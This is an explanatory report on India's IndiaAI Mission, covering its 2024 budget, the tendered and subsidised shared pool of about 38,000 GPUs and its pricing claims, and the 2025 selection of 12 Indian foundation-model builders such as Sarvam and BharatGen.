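# The IndiaAI Mission: India's shared GPUs and home-built AI models, from 2024 to the 2026 summit and after

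## What India set out to do in March 2024

The IndiaAI Mission is a central government programme that gives Indian companies, universities and public bodies cheap access to the chips that AI runs on, and supports building AI models in India. The Cabinet, chaired by Prime Minister Narendra Modi, approved it on 7 March 2024 with an outlay of ₹10,371.92 crore over five years. A crore is 10 million, so this is just under 104 billion rupees, or about $1.25 billion at the time, according to Analytics India Magazine's *Indian Govt Endorses IndiaAI Mission with ₹10371 Crore Funding*. The rupee has since weakened, which matters because the chips come from abroad. At the rate of 5 November 2026, 94.40 rupees to the dollar, the outlay is worth about $1.10 billion.

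The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY), the central ministry in charge of computing policy, runs the mission through a unit called IndiaAI. The mission later supported 12 model builders, including Sarvam AI, a start-up that develops language and speech models for Indian languages, and BharatGen, a model-building project led by the Indian Institute of Technology (IIT) Bombay. Both presented new models at the India AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026. *Democratising AI in India* (2026), a government explainer from the Press Information Bureau, describes the event as the first global AI summit in the Global South.

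### The seven pillars

The Cabinet's announcement on PMIndia, the prime minister's website, divides the mission into seven parts, which officials call pillars. The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) gave Parliament the planned split of the money that December in *Progress of IndiaAI Mission* (2024).

| Pillar | Planned, ₹ crore | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Compute Capacity | 4,563.36 | Government and private firms together provide 10,000 or more GPUs, plus a marketplace for AI services and ready-made models. |
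| Innovation Centre | 1,971.37 | The centre develops Indian multimodal models, which handle images or sound as well as text, and models for particular sectors. |
| Startup Financing | 1,942.50 | AI start-ups get funding from first idea to commercial product. |
| FutureSkills | 882.94 | Universities add AI courses, and smaller cities get laboratories that teach the basics. |
| Application Development | 689.05 | Developers build applications for problems that ministries and state departments put forward. |
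| Datasets Platform | 199.55 | Start-ups and researchers get non-personal data from a single website. |
| Safe & Trusted AI | 20.46 | Researchers develop tools, checklists and guidelines for responsible AI. |

Overheads take the remaining ₹102.69 crore. All these figures are allocations, not money spent. Computing power gets 44% of the total, computing, models and start-up finance together get more than 80%, and safety gets 0.2%.

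### What the chips are for

A GPU, or graphics processing unit, is a chip that does many calculations at once. Engineers first designed GPUs to draw images on screens, but the same design suits AI. A foundation model is a large model, trained on broad data, that developers can adapt to many tasks, such as translating, answering questions or writing code. It consists mostly of adjustable numbers called parameters or weights; GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, has 175 billion. A foundation model takes in and produces text as tokens, each of which is a word, part of a word or a single character.

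Training sets the parameters. The developer runs the model over a huge body of text, has it predict each next token, measures the error and shifts the parameters slightly to reduce it. A common rule of thumb puts the work at six arithmetic operations per parameter per token. BharatGen's first model makes a convenient example. It has 2.9 billion parameters, and its developers assembled 5 trillion tokens of text for it, as they report in *PARAM-1 BharatGen 2.9B Model* (2025). One pass through that text takes roughly

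6 × 2.9 billion × 5 trillion ≈ 8.7 × 10²² operations.

A single GPU that sustains 400 trillion operations a second would need almost seven years to train the model. A thousand of them would need two and a half days, if coordinating them took no time. A model with ten times the parameters, trained on the same text, would take the single GPU about 69 years and the thousand GPUs 25 days.

That would still be a small model by the leading companies' standards. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026), pre-training, the first and most compute-intensive stage, takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. The chips normally have to be close together on a very fast network because they exchange results throughout the run. Newer methods let developers spread training over several sites, which has loosened this requirement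 but not removed it.

Inference is the use of a trained model. Every question a user types sends new tokens through the model's parameters. One answer needs little computing power, but the total grows with the number of users, and a popular service can need thousands of GPUs for as long as it runs.

Some developers publish their models' parameters, or weights, and anyone with suitable machines can download, run and adapt these open-weight models. The owner of a closed model keeps the parameters on its own servers, sells access over the internet, and can change the price or withdraw the service.

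### Where the figure of 10,000 stood

The Cabinet's target was smaller than the 24,500 GPUs the government's own advisers had recommended. MeitY set up seven working groups on AI in 2023, and ministers released their advice on 13 October that year, as Telangana Today's *AI working groups recommend setting up 24,500 GPUs of compute infra* (2023) reported. The group on computing included Vivek Raghavan, a co-founder of Sarvam AI, who was listed under the EkStep Foundation.

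The expert report from IndiaAI planned three tiers of computing centres. The first was a single cluster of 10,000 GPUs for training large models. Four regional centres would hold another 7,000 GPUs in total, and 12 smaller centres would hold 7,500 in total. Of the GPUs outside the main cluster, 10,000 were for inference, which the expert group estimated would be enough to serve up to one lakh (100,000) users at once. India had very little computing capacity of this kind at the time. Its main public AI machine, AIRAWAT, was rated at 410 AI petaflops (a petaflop is a million billion operations a second), while the group wanted 40,000 for the training cluster alone.

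The figure of "10,000 or more" GPUs matches the first tier. But the Cabinet set only a number and a method, public-private partnership, and did not require the GPUs to be in one cluster. Ten thousand GPUs spread across several companies' data centres can serve hundreds of start-ups and university groups with modest jobs, but they are much less useful to a developer training one very large model. MeitY chose to spread the GPUs across providers, and invited private companies to bid from August 2024.

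The computing pillar's budget was about $550 million over five years for the whole country, at the March 2024 exchange rate. Bengio and colleagues put the cost of developing a single leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. India could not have matched the largest American and Chinese developers with this budget, and the Cabinet's announcement did not set that as a goal.

### The problem as officials saw it

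Much of the official case for the mission was about cost. The 2023 working group listed the price of high-performance computing among the main obstacles for start-ups and small businesses, along with a shortage of skilled people and poor access outside the big cities. In its February 2026 explainer, the government likewise said that only a few large institutions had enough computing power to develop AI.

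Jain (2025), in *Democratising Access to AI Infrastructure*, a white paper for the government's Principal Scientific Adviser, puts India's share of the world's AI computing power below 5%, against more than 70% for the United States and China together. He writes that India hosts nearly a fifth of the world's data but has 3% of the world's data-centre capacity. He concludes that domestic capacity decides whether India can train large models at home or must rely on foreign cloud companies, which is the consequence the mission's supporters care about most.

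The Cabinet summed up its aims in a slogan, "Making AI in India and Making AI Work for India". These are separate goals, since a foreign model that handled Marathi or Odia well, at a price Indians could pay, would meet the second but not the first. Officials tended to link them with an argument about language. The Press Information Bureau's *India AI Stack* (2026) argues that Indian-built models will suit local languages and needs better and reduce dependence on foreign models.

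### Why Indian languages are hard for AI models

The Eighth Schedule of India's constitution lists 22 languages, which officials call the scheduled languages. Models learn a language from text, and these languages have little digital text. *Scaling Synthetic Pre-training Data and Evaluation for Indic LLMs* (NVIDIA and AI4Bharat, 2026) compares two large open collections of web text. The English one has more than 14 trillion words, over 1,200 times the 11.17 billion words of Hindi in the multilingual one. Hindi is the best supplied of the 22 languages, or close to it. *BhashaKritika* (2025) gives a less extreme comparison because it uses a collection assembled specially for Indian languages. That collection has 251 billion tokens for all 22 languages, against 5 to 15 trillion in the usual English collections.

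Part of the reason is that many Indians type their own languages in Latin letters, often mixed with English, so they produce little text in the native script. Other text exists only on paper. BharatGen's developers took some of their Hindi text from scanned books and government-funded translations.

Bengio and colleagues report that AI systems still tended to do worse in languages with less training text. Machine translation is the quickest way to produce more text, and by October 2026 NVIDIA and AI4Bharat had used it to produce about 2.8 trillion tokens in the 22 languages, all from English documents. Such text can teach a model chemistry in Tamil, but it is a poor source for what people in Tamil Nadu know and write about. Given this shortage of original text, the 2% of the mission's budget that went to datasets looks small.

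The second difficulty is price. Companies that sell access to models charge by the token, a piece of text cut by a program called a tokenizer. The tokenizer's vocabulary comes from the most frequent strings in the text its makers used. If that text was mostly English, the tokenizer keeps common English words whole but splits an Odia word into many tokens. A customer writing in Odia then pays more for the same sentence, waits longer for the answer, and can fit less text into a single request.

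Arimbur, Ghosh and Sam (2026), in *The Indic Token Tax in 2026*, compared token counts for 2,009 sentences that exist in English and in the Indian languages. With the tokenizer of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model when the Cabinet met, Hindi needed 4.78 times as many tokens as English. GPT-4o, released two months later, reduced the Hindi ratio to 1.57, but Odia still needed 5.01 times as many tokens as English. As an example, they estimate that a customer-service chatbot on GPT-4o handling 100,000 chats a month would cost ₹56,640 a month in English, ₹89,145 in Hindi and ₹283,601 in Odia.

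The penalty was real, and for some languages it still is, but a foreign company removed most of it for Hindi with one new tokenizer. Arimbur and colleagues also found that prices per token differ between models by more than the penalty. The language argument is a good reason for better tokenizers and more text, but it is not enough to decide who should build the models.

### What "sovereign" can mean

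The other argument is about control. The Cabinet promised that the mission would "ensure the tech sovereignty of India", and MeitY's announcement, *Cabinet Approves Over Rs 10,300 Crore for IndiaAI Mission* (Press Information Bureau, 2024), used the phrase "technological self-reliance". Neither text defines the term it uses.

Singh and Sengupta (2025), in *Sovereign AI*, offer a definition that at least shows what the disagreement is about. They split sovereignty into data (D), computing (C), models (M) and norms (N), the last meaning local languages, values and priorities. Each gets a score from 0 to 1, and a country's overall score is a weighted sum:

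S = w_D·D + w_C·C + w_M·M + w_N·N, where the weights add up to 1.

On this account, sovereignty is a matter of degree. The weights are a political choice, so two governments with identical chips, data and models could reach different scores, each correct by its own standards. The score for models also includes a term that multiplies data (D) by computing power (C), so money spent on models achieves less where either is short.

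For judging particular claims, a plainer list of five things that a country might control is more useful.

- Chips: who designs and makes the GPUs, and could another government stop their sale? Singh and Sengupta note that American firms design most of the advanced ones and that factories in Taiwan and South Korea make them. The Indian government's own Digital India website describes GPUs as "primarily manufactured in one country".
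- Data centres: are the machines on Indian soil, and who owns and operates them? A foreign company can own a data centre in Mumbai. *The Environmental Cost of Digital Sovereignty* (2026) uses the term "cloud sovereignty" for questions of hosting location and access.
- Data: does the law merely require companies to store data in India, or do Indian institutions also control who may use it? Singh and Sengupta call the first localization and reserve "data sovereignty" for the second.
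- Model weights: did Indian developers train the parameters from nothing, adapt a foreign model with open weights, or rent access to a closed one? Whoever holds a copy of the weights can go on running the model after its maker has lost interest or turned hostile. A renter cannot.
- Legal control: whose courts and regulators can give orders to the company that runs the system? *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) takes up a distinction between the capacity to run AI and the autonomy to set rules for it, and a state can have the second without owning any model. The reverse gap also exists. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (2026) separates legal from operational control: a government may own a data centre outright and still need a foreign supplier to keep it working.

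## How the shared pool of 38,000 GPUs was assembled and priced

Private data-centre companies, rather than the government, buy the GPUs and rent them out by the hour at prices set through a public tender. The IndiaAI Mission pays part of the bill for users it has approved. This let India announce a large pool quickly with little public money up front, but the advertised total counts GPUs that companies have promised to supply. In mid-2025, they had installed about half of them.

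### How the lowest bid becomes the price

On 16 August 2024 IndiaAI published a request for empanelment, an invitation to join a list of approved suppliers. According to NDTV, the ministry said in the bid document that it was not offering to buy anything. A company on the list had to make at least 1,000 "AI compute units" available within six months of signing, and would stay on the list for 36 months. IndiaAI would pay only its share of the cost of the hours that approved users consumed, so the company risked losing money on idle machines. A unit had to perform only 15 trillion operations a second, while the GPU in the earlier training example sustained 400 trillion.

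Nineteen companies applied. According to MeitY's *Union Minister of Electronics & IT, Railways and I&B announces major initiatives* (2025), 13 passed an initial document check, and a technical committee approved ten of those. IndiaAI opened the ten price bids on 22 January 2025. Each company had quoted an hourly price for every type of chip it wanted to offer, both for on-demand use and for reservations of one, six or twelve months. The lowest bid for each type, known as L1, set the price. The lowest bidder joined the list first, and the others could offer that type only if they matched that price.

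In January 2025, E2E Networks made the lowest on-demand bid for the Nvidia H100 SXM, the version of the H100 that Nvidia mounts eight to a board with fast links between them. It bid ₹170 an hour. In the second round, Cyfuture bid ₹153, exactly 10% less, according to MeitY's *India’s Common Compute Capacity Crosses 34,000 GPUs* (2025). Cyfuture also bid exactly 10% below the earlier lowest prices for several other chips. Its H100 bid set the price for the rest of the pool's H100s, although IndiaAI's list of providers shows it supplying only 168 of the 16,496, or about 1%.

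The method works less well where few companies compete. For a server with eight H100s of the PCIe version, which fits an ordinary server slot, Locuz made the lowest first-round bid at ₹9,966 an hour. That was ₹1,246 per GPU, more than seven times what E2E bid for an H100 SXM. By the second round, Vensysco had lowered the price of the server to ₹2,008 an hour.

L1 prices depend heavily on which companies bid, and other oddities remain in IndiaAI's *Price Calculator*. A set of eight 40 GB A100s costs ₹3,176 an hour, while a set of eight 80 GB A100s costs ₹1,087. A single H200 SXM is cheaper than a single H100 SXM, although it is newer and has more memory.

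### From 18,693 GPUs to 38,231

The ten companies together offered 18,693 GPUs, nearly twice the Cabinet's target. Business Standard's *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (2026) lists 12,896 H100s and 1,480 H200s among them. The IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, announced "18,000+ GPUs" on 30 January 2025, before the companies had agreed to match the lowest bids.

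The number of GPUs on offer fell when the companies had to decide whether to supply them at L1 (lowest-bid) prices. In February an official put it at about 14,000, according to *10 Firms Set To Provide 14K GPUs* (Agrawal, 2025). On 21 March the ministry told Parliament that the companies had offered 14,517 at L1 prices, over a fifth fewer than they had originally offered (MeitY, *Democratization of AI Infrastructure*, 2025). Two weeks earlier, the Press Information Bureau's *India's AI Revolution* (2025) still described a facility "equipped with 18,693" GPUs.

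From February 2025 IndiaAI invited new proposals every quarter, priced at or below the existing L1 rates. Seven companies took part in the second round, four of them new: Cyfuture, Ishan Infotech, Netmagic and Sify. On 30 May the ministry announced that they had added 15,916 GPUs to an existing 18,417, for a total of 34,333. More than half of the new GPUs came from one company, Yotta Data Services, which offered 8,192 of Nvidia's newer B200s.

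Officials expected the third round to bring the total to about 46,000 by 10 June, according to *India Likely to Possess 46K GPUs in a Fortnight* (Aryan, 2025). The round brought 3,850 chips and no new companies. The chips were 1,300 H100s from Locuz, 800 H200s and 700 L4s from Sify, and 1,050 TPUs from Sify and Ishan, according to a breakdown from IndiaAI's chief executive, Abhishek Singh, reproduced in TelecomLive's *Third tender set to add 3,800 GPUs to IndiaAI GPU cluster*. A TPU is an AI chip that Google designs and rents out through its own cloud.

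The figure of 38,000 comes from adding this round's 3,850 chips to the government's July 2025 count of 34,381, reported in Lokmat Times' *IndiaAI Mission* (2025). The sum is 38,231, which matches the total in *IndiaAI Mission Onboards 38,231 GPUs, Approves 190 Projects to Boost Ecosystem* (2026), so that total already includes the TPUs. But the Press Information Bureau's February 2026 explainer listed "more than 38,000 high-end GPUs" and a further 1,050 TPUs "in addition", which appears to count the TPUs twice. Without the TPUs and 1,200 AI chips designed by Amazon, the pool had about 36,000 GPUs.

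IndiaAI's undated list of providers has a higher total of 45,081. Additional TPUs make up two-thirds of the increase over 38,231. The government also announced about 20,000 more GPUs at the February 2026 summit.

### Why a single count misleads

The table combines the numbers in IndiaAI's provider list with the single-chip, on-demand L1 prices in its calculator. The last column assumes the user gets the full 40% subsidy.

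| Chip | Number offered | Memory, GB | L1 price, ₹ per hour | User pays, ₹ per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia B200 | 8,192 | 180 | 290.70 | 174 |
| Nvidia H200 SXM | 7,916 (all H200s) | 141 | 140.00 | 84 |
| Nvidia H100 SXM | 16,496 (all H100s) | 80 | 153.00 | 92 |
| Nvidia A100, 80 GB version | 676 (all A100s) | 80 | 135.90 | 82 |
| Google Trillium TPU | 5,548 | 32 | 114.94 | 69 |
| Nvidia L40S | 1,973 | 48 | 67.50 | 41 |
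| Nvidia L4 | 1,608 | 24 | 44.86 | 27 |
| AMD, Intel and Amazon chips | 2,672 | 32–256 | 57.60–169.20 | 35–102 |

In the total of 38,000, an L4 and a B200 each count as one GPU. On the 16-bit arithmetic common in training, Nvidia rates the H100 at about eight times the speed of the L4, and the B200 at more than twice the speed of the H100. The chips also differ in memory. A model with 70 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 140 GB before it processes any text. It fits on one B200 or two H100s, but would need six L4s.

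IndiaAI's *Ready Reckoner for Compute Users* (2026) suggests the L4 for detecting signatures, translating text and running small language models, and the L40S for verifying faces. An H100 would be an expensive choice for these jobs. The guide is less reliable for large models. It recommends a server with eight H100s for "Foundation Model Training" at 70 to 100 billion parameters. By the earlier rule of thumb, such a server would take about 21 years to train a 70-billion-parameter model once through 5 trillion tokens. Presumably IndiaAI means adapting a model that someone else has already trained.

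High-end H100, H200 and B200 chips make up 72% of the pool. The chips are spread across data centres in Mumbai, Navi Mumbai, Hyderabad, Bengaluru, Noida and Jamnagar, according to Construction World's *IndiaAI Mission Expands AI Tools Courses and Compute Capacity*.

Yotta, backed by the Hiranandani property group, has 17,408 chips on the list, or 39% of the total, including every B200 and half of the H100s. Ishan Infotech follows with 5,552, then Locuz with 4,400, Sify with 3,504 and E2E with 3,401. Two of India's best-known business groups offer far fewer, with 1,000 chips from Reliance's Jio Platforms and 1,060 from Tata Communications. Half of the 14 companies offer between 1,000 and 1,080, barely above the minimum for joining.

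IndiaAI names Google Cloud as the cloud provider for both Ishan and Sify, which together account for a fifth of the pool. GPUs listed under an Indian company's name may therefore not be run by an Indian company.

### How a user gets computing time

Users apply through the IndiaAI Compute Portal, which opened in March 2025. They log in with a government digital identity and upload proof that they qualify. According to IndiaAI's *Are You Eligible?*, a researcher needs either an h-index of at least 5 (five papers with at least five citations each), 150 total citations, or a paper in a journal of sufficient standing. A start-up needs official recognition, experience in AI, and either ₹50 lakh in annual revenue or ₹1 crore in funding.

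An approved user then submits a project proposal with a draft bill and an optional subsidy request. IndiaAI automatically approves requests below 5,000 GPU-hours. A committee decides on larger ones, taking applications from the 1st to the 25th of each month and publishing its list on the 10th of the next. The user must start within 30 days of approval and pays the provider whatever the subsidy does not cover.

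Five thousand GPU-hours would run an eight-GPU server for 26 days, which is plenty for adapting an existing model. Training even a small model from scratch takes far more, about 60,000 GPU-hours in the earlier BharatGen example.

Takshashila Institution's *Democratising Compute in India* (2026) argues that the subsidy saves developers money but makes them wait, a complaint that applies mainly to projects above 5,000 GPU-hours. The think tank would prefer vouchers that developers could spend at once on any cloud meeting open standards, provided they publish the resulting models and datasets. It accepts that cheap computing is scarce and that somebody must vet the applicants. Someone would still have to decide who gets a voucher, but developers would have a wider choice of suppliers.

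### What ₹65 an hour is an average of

Officials have advertised several prices. The Press Information Bureau gave ₹100 an hour in early March 2025. When the portal opened that month, Vaishnaw said ₹67, according to Daily Excelsior's *GPUs will be available at Rs 67/hr on IndiaAI compute portal*. By July the price was ₹65, and the Press Information Bureau still gave that price during the February 2026 summit.

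It is an average over all types of chip, after the subsidy. Lokmat Times reported it as such in July 2025, alongside a price of ₹92 for an H100. The average L1 price in the first round was ₹115.85, according to MeitY's *Current Status of AI Hardware Infrastructure* (2025), another answer to Parliament. With the government paying 40%, the user's share is

₹115.85 × 0.6 = ₹69.51.

For the subsidised price to average ₹65, the L1 price would have to average about ₹108, which is plausible after the second-round cuts. Business Standard reports an L1 price of around ₹140 for the H100, or ₹84 after the subsidy. These prices are for a single H100 NVL, a version built to work in linked pairs. The SXM version, used for large training runs, costs ₹153, or ₹92 after the subsidy.

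It matters how officials calculated the average. In the same answer, the ministry classed 15,120 of the 18,693 GPUs as "high precision" and gave their average price as ₹150. If both averages were over individual chips, the overall figure could not be below

15,120 × ₹150 ÷ 18,693 ≈ ₹121,

even with the other 3,573 chips free of charge. Yet the ministry's overall average was ₹115.85. The likeliest explanation is that officials averaged the lines of a price list, so that a line for a few L4s counted as much as a line for thousands of H100s.

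The average L1 price in the table, weighted by the number of chips, is about ₹162, of which the user pays about ₹97. Even at the 12-month reservation prices, the lowest on offer, the user would pay ₹76. The provider list and the calculator may not date from the same month, but that could hardly explain a gap this large. The ₹65 figure is an average calculated on some other basis, and it is well below what a typical GPU in the pool costs.

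Suppose a start-up reserves a server with eight H100 SXMs for 30 days. The server's one-month rate is ₹1,072.80 an hour, so 720 hours cost ₹7.72 lakh. With the full 40% subsidy, the start-up pays ₹4.63 lakh, about $4,900 at the November 2026 exchange rate. At ₹65 per GPU-hour, it would have expected to pay ₹3.74 lakh. The start-up would also have to go through the committee, because eight GPUs for a month come to 5,760 GPU-hours. Some users may pay more, because 40% is the maximum subsidy for ordinary projects, though builders of foundation models have had larger subsidies.

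### Whether that is a third of the world price

The Press Information Bureau described ₹65 as "nearly one third of the global average cost", which implies a global average of about ₹195, or $2.07. In March 2025 the bureau had given a higher global cost of $2.50 to $3 an hour. That range fits an H100 but is far too high for an L4, so it is a poor comparison for an average price that covers both.

An Indian user pays ₹92, or $0.97, for an H100, which is 32% to 39% of the official range for the same chip. The claim is therefore roughly right for the most important chip in the pool, even though ₹65 is the wrong figure to support it. But the range is from early 2025, and rental prices change quickly. If an H100 now rents for $2 elsewhere, the Indian user pays almost half the world price. A good part of the saving also comes from the public subsidy. Before the subsidy, an H100 costs $1.62, or 54%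 to 65% of the official range.

The discount is larger against commercial prices in India. Shakti Cloud, Yotta's commercial service, listed H100s in a managed cluster at ₹386 per GPU-hour in 2025, and a subsidised user of the portal pays less than a quarter of that for an H100. This comparison somewhat overstates the discount, because Shakti Cloud's price includes software for scheduling jobs across the cluster and large customers rarely pay list prices.

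The discounts the ministry published with the first bids warrant more caution. It compared E2E's ₹170 for a single H100 SXM with a "market price" of ₹480, which is more than $5 and well above its own estimate of the global cost. For a server with eight of these GPUs, it calculated an 88% discount from a market price of ₹11,208, or ₹1,401 per GPU.

### Onboarded and installed

Officials call a GPU "onboarded" once a company has contracted to offer it, even if the company hasn't bought it yet. In February 2025 the ministry told Parliament that 14,461 of the 18,693 GPUs were already installed and ready for use. Eleven days later, Agrawal, citing an unnamed official, reported that just over 10,000 were available and that companies including Jio and CtrlS Datacenters still had to buy about 4,000. The two figures may not conflict, since some companies with working machines had probably refused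 to rent them out at L1 prices.

The best-known figure for installed GPUs, 17,374 out of 34,333, appears in Outlook Business' *Govt to Extend IndiaAI Incentives to 8 Homegrown Foundational-Model Teams*, published shortly before the government named its second group of model builders in 2025. The figure is probably a little older than the article, since Outlook Business' *Over 17,000 GPUs successfully installed Under Govt’s IndiaAI Mission* gives "over 17,300" in connection with a meeting on 16 June 2025, at which IndiaAI and the providers reviewed the installations one by one. Jio and CtrlS had not yet deployed any GPUs and replied that they had until 7 August, six months after their letters of intent.

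Having half the GPUs installed was reasonable for June 2025, since the second-round companies had had only weeks to order any. That share is little evidence of how many were installed in 2026, and the later official totals, including the 38,231 of March 2026, count onboarded GPUs rather than installed ones. Takshashila Institution put the number in use at 15,114 in February 2026, out of about 40,000 on offer. At least that many must have been installed by then, and possibly more, since some installed GPUs may have been idle.

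The gap costs the government nothing directly, because it pays only for the hours people use. But it gives the companies less reason to install more GPUs, since a provider with few customers gains little by adding B200s at L1 prices. By October 2026 officials were telling Business Standard that uptake in India was too low, and that they would probably encourage the companies to sell computing time to customers anywhere in the world at commercial rates.

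Officials had also changed the terms of the latest round, for 10,000 new GPUs. The government would now buy five years' worth of GPU time from the winning companies and allocate it as users applied, which moves the risk of idle machines from the companies to the state. Ten thousand GPUs running continuously for five years provide 438 million GPU-hours. At the lowest reserved price for an H100 SXM, ₹117 an hour, that would cost about ₹5,125 crore, more than the ₹4,563 crore that the Cabinet set aside for the whole computing pillar. Officials would need to choose cheaper chips, buy fewer hours or find more money.

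The mission has also taken a small step towards owning a machine. ANI's *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026) reports 15 providers by August 2026 and mentions an order for a 1.1-exaflop AI system. That is nearly three times the rating of AIRAWAT, India's main public AI machine in 2023, but equal to only about 1,100 H100s.

### The pool beside a single private site

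In March 2025 the Press Information Bureau wrote that the 18,693 GPUs amounted to nearly nine times the computing capacity of DeepSeek, a Chinese model with open weights, and about two-thirds of what ChatGPT ran on. The comparison made the pool look stronger than it was, because ten companies were to supply the GPUs and many unrelated users were to share them, while DeepSeek's developers could use all of theirs for one model.

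Compute Forecast's *Yotta’s $7.5B GPU Bet Reshapes India’s AI Race* (2026) reports that Yotta plans to install 95,000 Nvidia GPUs in Delhi. This single private project would have two and a half times as many GPUs as the 38,231 that the mission had onboarded to its shared pool by March 2026, and would cost nearly seven times the mission's five-year outlay. Compute Forecast is a small trade site and the report describes a plan, so the number may change. Google's $15 billion AI hub in Visakhapatnam is twice as expensive as Yotta's project.

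Yotta has the pool's two biggest blocks of identical chips, 8,192 H100s and 8,192 B200s. Either would be close to the 10,000-GPU training cluster that the government's advisers wanted in 2023, if Yotta kept the whole block at one site and gave it to one customer.

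## How the model builders were chosen in 2025

On 30 January 2025, the day Ashwini Vaishnaw announced the first 18,000 GPUs, IndiaAI invited start-ups, researchers and entrepreneurs to propose foundation models trained on Indian data. It received 506 proposals in three months and chose 12 builders, four that spring and eight in September. Official and press accounts differ on the state's share of the builders' computing bills, with figures ranging from 25% to 100%.

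### Ten days after DeepSeek-R1

The Chinese company DeepSeek had released its R1 model ten days before the call. R1 handled hard problems in mathematics and programming about as well as OpenAI's best public model, and DeepSeek published its weights. Its low cost surprised people even more. DeepSeek had reported that the main training run for V3, R1's base model, took 2.8 million GPU-hours, or about $5.6 million at a rental price of $2 an hour. That figure excluded salaries, earlier experiments and the further training that produced R1, but it was a tiny fraction of the hundreds of millions of dollars that people associated with a leading model.

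India could afford a run of that size. According to MeitY, E2E Networks had just bid ₹139 an hour for an H100 reserved for six months. At that price, 2.8 million GPU-hours would cost ₹39 crore, about 2% of the budget of the Innovation Centre, the pillar that funds models. *India Pushes to Build Indigenous AI* reports that several Indian AI leaders were inspired by how little DeepSeek had spent.

The plan for an Indian model predated DeepSeek's R1. During the 2024 general election, officials were already preparing to put an initial ₹2,000 crore into one, according to IndBiz's *India to launch custom AI model with INR 2,000 cr. investment*. DeepSeek made the plan look affordable and also made it urgent. Vaishnaw promised several Indian models within eight to ten months, according to Aryan (2025) in *India's foundation artificial intelligence model in 8-10 months*. The deadline was therefore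 the end of November 2025, but Sarvam, the first builder on the list, presented its large models in February 2026.

### How IndiaAI judged the proposals

Applicants could propose large, small or multimodal language models. The Malayalam newspaper Janmabhumi printed the terms of the call, which told judges to consider the team's record, technical approach, plan for obtaining data, timetable, proposed uses, ethics, prospects for maintaining and scaling the model, and budget. Teams already developing a model could apply, and those that were not yet companies had 30 days after selection to incorporate. IndiaAI attached no weights to the criteria, so applicants could not tell whether experience in training models would count for more than a good idea for helping farmers.

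It is also unclear who the judges were. According to Daily Excelsior, Vaishnaw told reporters that a technical and legal committee would evaluate the proposals, much as in India's semiconductor programme. IndiaAI's *Information webinar on call for proposals for India’s foundation AI models* mentions only "a panel of experts from IndiaAI". India's AI field is small, and Vivek Raghavan of Sarvam had advised the government on computing in 2023. Without the panel's names, outsiders cannot check whether any member had ties to an applicant.

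The timetable favoured teams that were ready early. IndiaAI reviewed proposals in monthly batches, first come, first served, and planned to close the call after six months or as soon as it had selected enough. By early March it had received 67 proposals, 22 of them for large language models, according to Outlook Business' *22 of 67 AI Project Proposals Under IndiaAI Mission For Building LLMs* (2025). IndiaAI extended the deadline because of the response, and the total reached 506 by the final deadline of 30 April, according to its *Building India's Foundational AI Models*. It had selected Sarvam, its first and best-known choice, four days earlier, before all the rival proposals were in. About one proposal in 42 eventually succeeded.

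### The 12 builders

MeitY announced Soket, Gnani and Gan AI on 30 May 2025, and Vaishnaw urged the teams to aim for the world's top five in their fields. The other eight builders followed on 18 September. The table gives the plans for the first four as MeitY described them in May. The other eight plans come from a 2026 white paper by Jain and Thakur for the government's Principal Scientific Adviser, which lists all 12 projects.

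| Builder | Chosen | Parameters promised | What the model was for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarvam AI | April | 120B | Open-source language model for government and public services |
| Soket AI | May | 120B | Open-source model for India's languages, aimed at defence, healthcare and education |
| Gnani AI | May | 14B | Real-time speech processing in several languages, with reasoning |
| Gan AI | May | 70B | Text-to-speech of "superhuman" quality |
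| Avataar AI | September | Up to 70B | AI avatars for farming, healthcare and government |
| BharatGen | September | 2B to 1,000B | Open-source multilingual and multimodal models for general use |
| Fractal Analytics | September | Up to 70B | Reasoning in science, mathematics and medicine |
| Tech Mahindra | September | 8B | Indian languages, especially Hindi dialects, plus a platform for AI agents |
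| ZenteiQ | September | 8B to 80B | Engineering and scientific computing |
| GenLoop | September | 2B | Three small models covering all 22 scheduled languages, one of them for moderating content |
| Intellihealth | September | 20B | Screening for neurological disorders from EEGs, recordings of the brain's electrical activity |
| Shodh AI | September | 7B | Discovery of new materials |

The model sizes were plans, and some soon changed. *India Pushes to Build Indigenous AI* lists Sarvam's model at 70 billion parameters. MeitY put it at 120 billion a few weeks later, and Sarvam eventually built a model with 105 billion.

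The language argument that officials made for the mission barely applies to the Intellihealth, ZenteiQ and Shodh AI projects. An EEG looks the same whether the patient speaks Tamil or English, and a simulation of an engine part doesn't depend on language either. The case for funding these projects has to rest on what their models can do, or on India's wish to have such skills at home.

The September list also leaned towards smaller, more specialised models. Vaishnaw told Business Standard that models built for a particular sector's problems would be more effective and more in demand, though India would still need large general ones. By July 2026 the government had identified 20 proposals for support, according to Indian Infrastructure's *Government identifies 20 indigenous AI model proposals under IndiaAI mission* (2026).

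BharatGen, the most ambitious of the 12, got by far the most money. The Tribune's *India’s sovereign AI BharatGen secures Rs 988.6 crore under IndiaAI Mission* lists nine member institutions, including six Indian Institutes of Technology. *BharatGen is highest-funded AI entity with $112-mn grant* (Das, 2025) describes it as a non-profit consortium and the largest recipient in a round of about ₹1,500 crore. Its ₹988.6 crore was about two-thirds of the total. If the round covered only the eight September builders, the other seven would average about ₹73 crore each.

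The grant equals half of what the Cabinet had planned for the whole Innovation Centre over five years. At the time, BharatGen's main language model was Param-1, with 2.9 billion parameters, and the project was promising one up to 345 times larger. Giving this much to a project less than a year old was risky. But a university consortium that publishes its models is a natural candidate for a public grant, since it has no investors who would profit and would find it hard to raise private money.

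### Who paid for Sarvam's 4,096 GPUs

Approved users of the shared pool could get up to 40% off their computing bills. Builders of foundation models may have had better terms. Inc42's *Govt To Offer 100% Compute Subsidy To Sarvam, Others For Foundational Models* reported that an unnamed source had told the news site Moneycontrol that these builders were getting a 100% subsidy, and that the 40% limit applied to other work. In February 2026, the Press Information Bureau wrote that start-ups developing models got "up to 25% of compute costs" through a mix of grants and equity.

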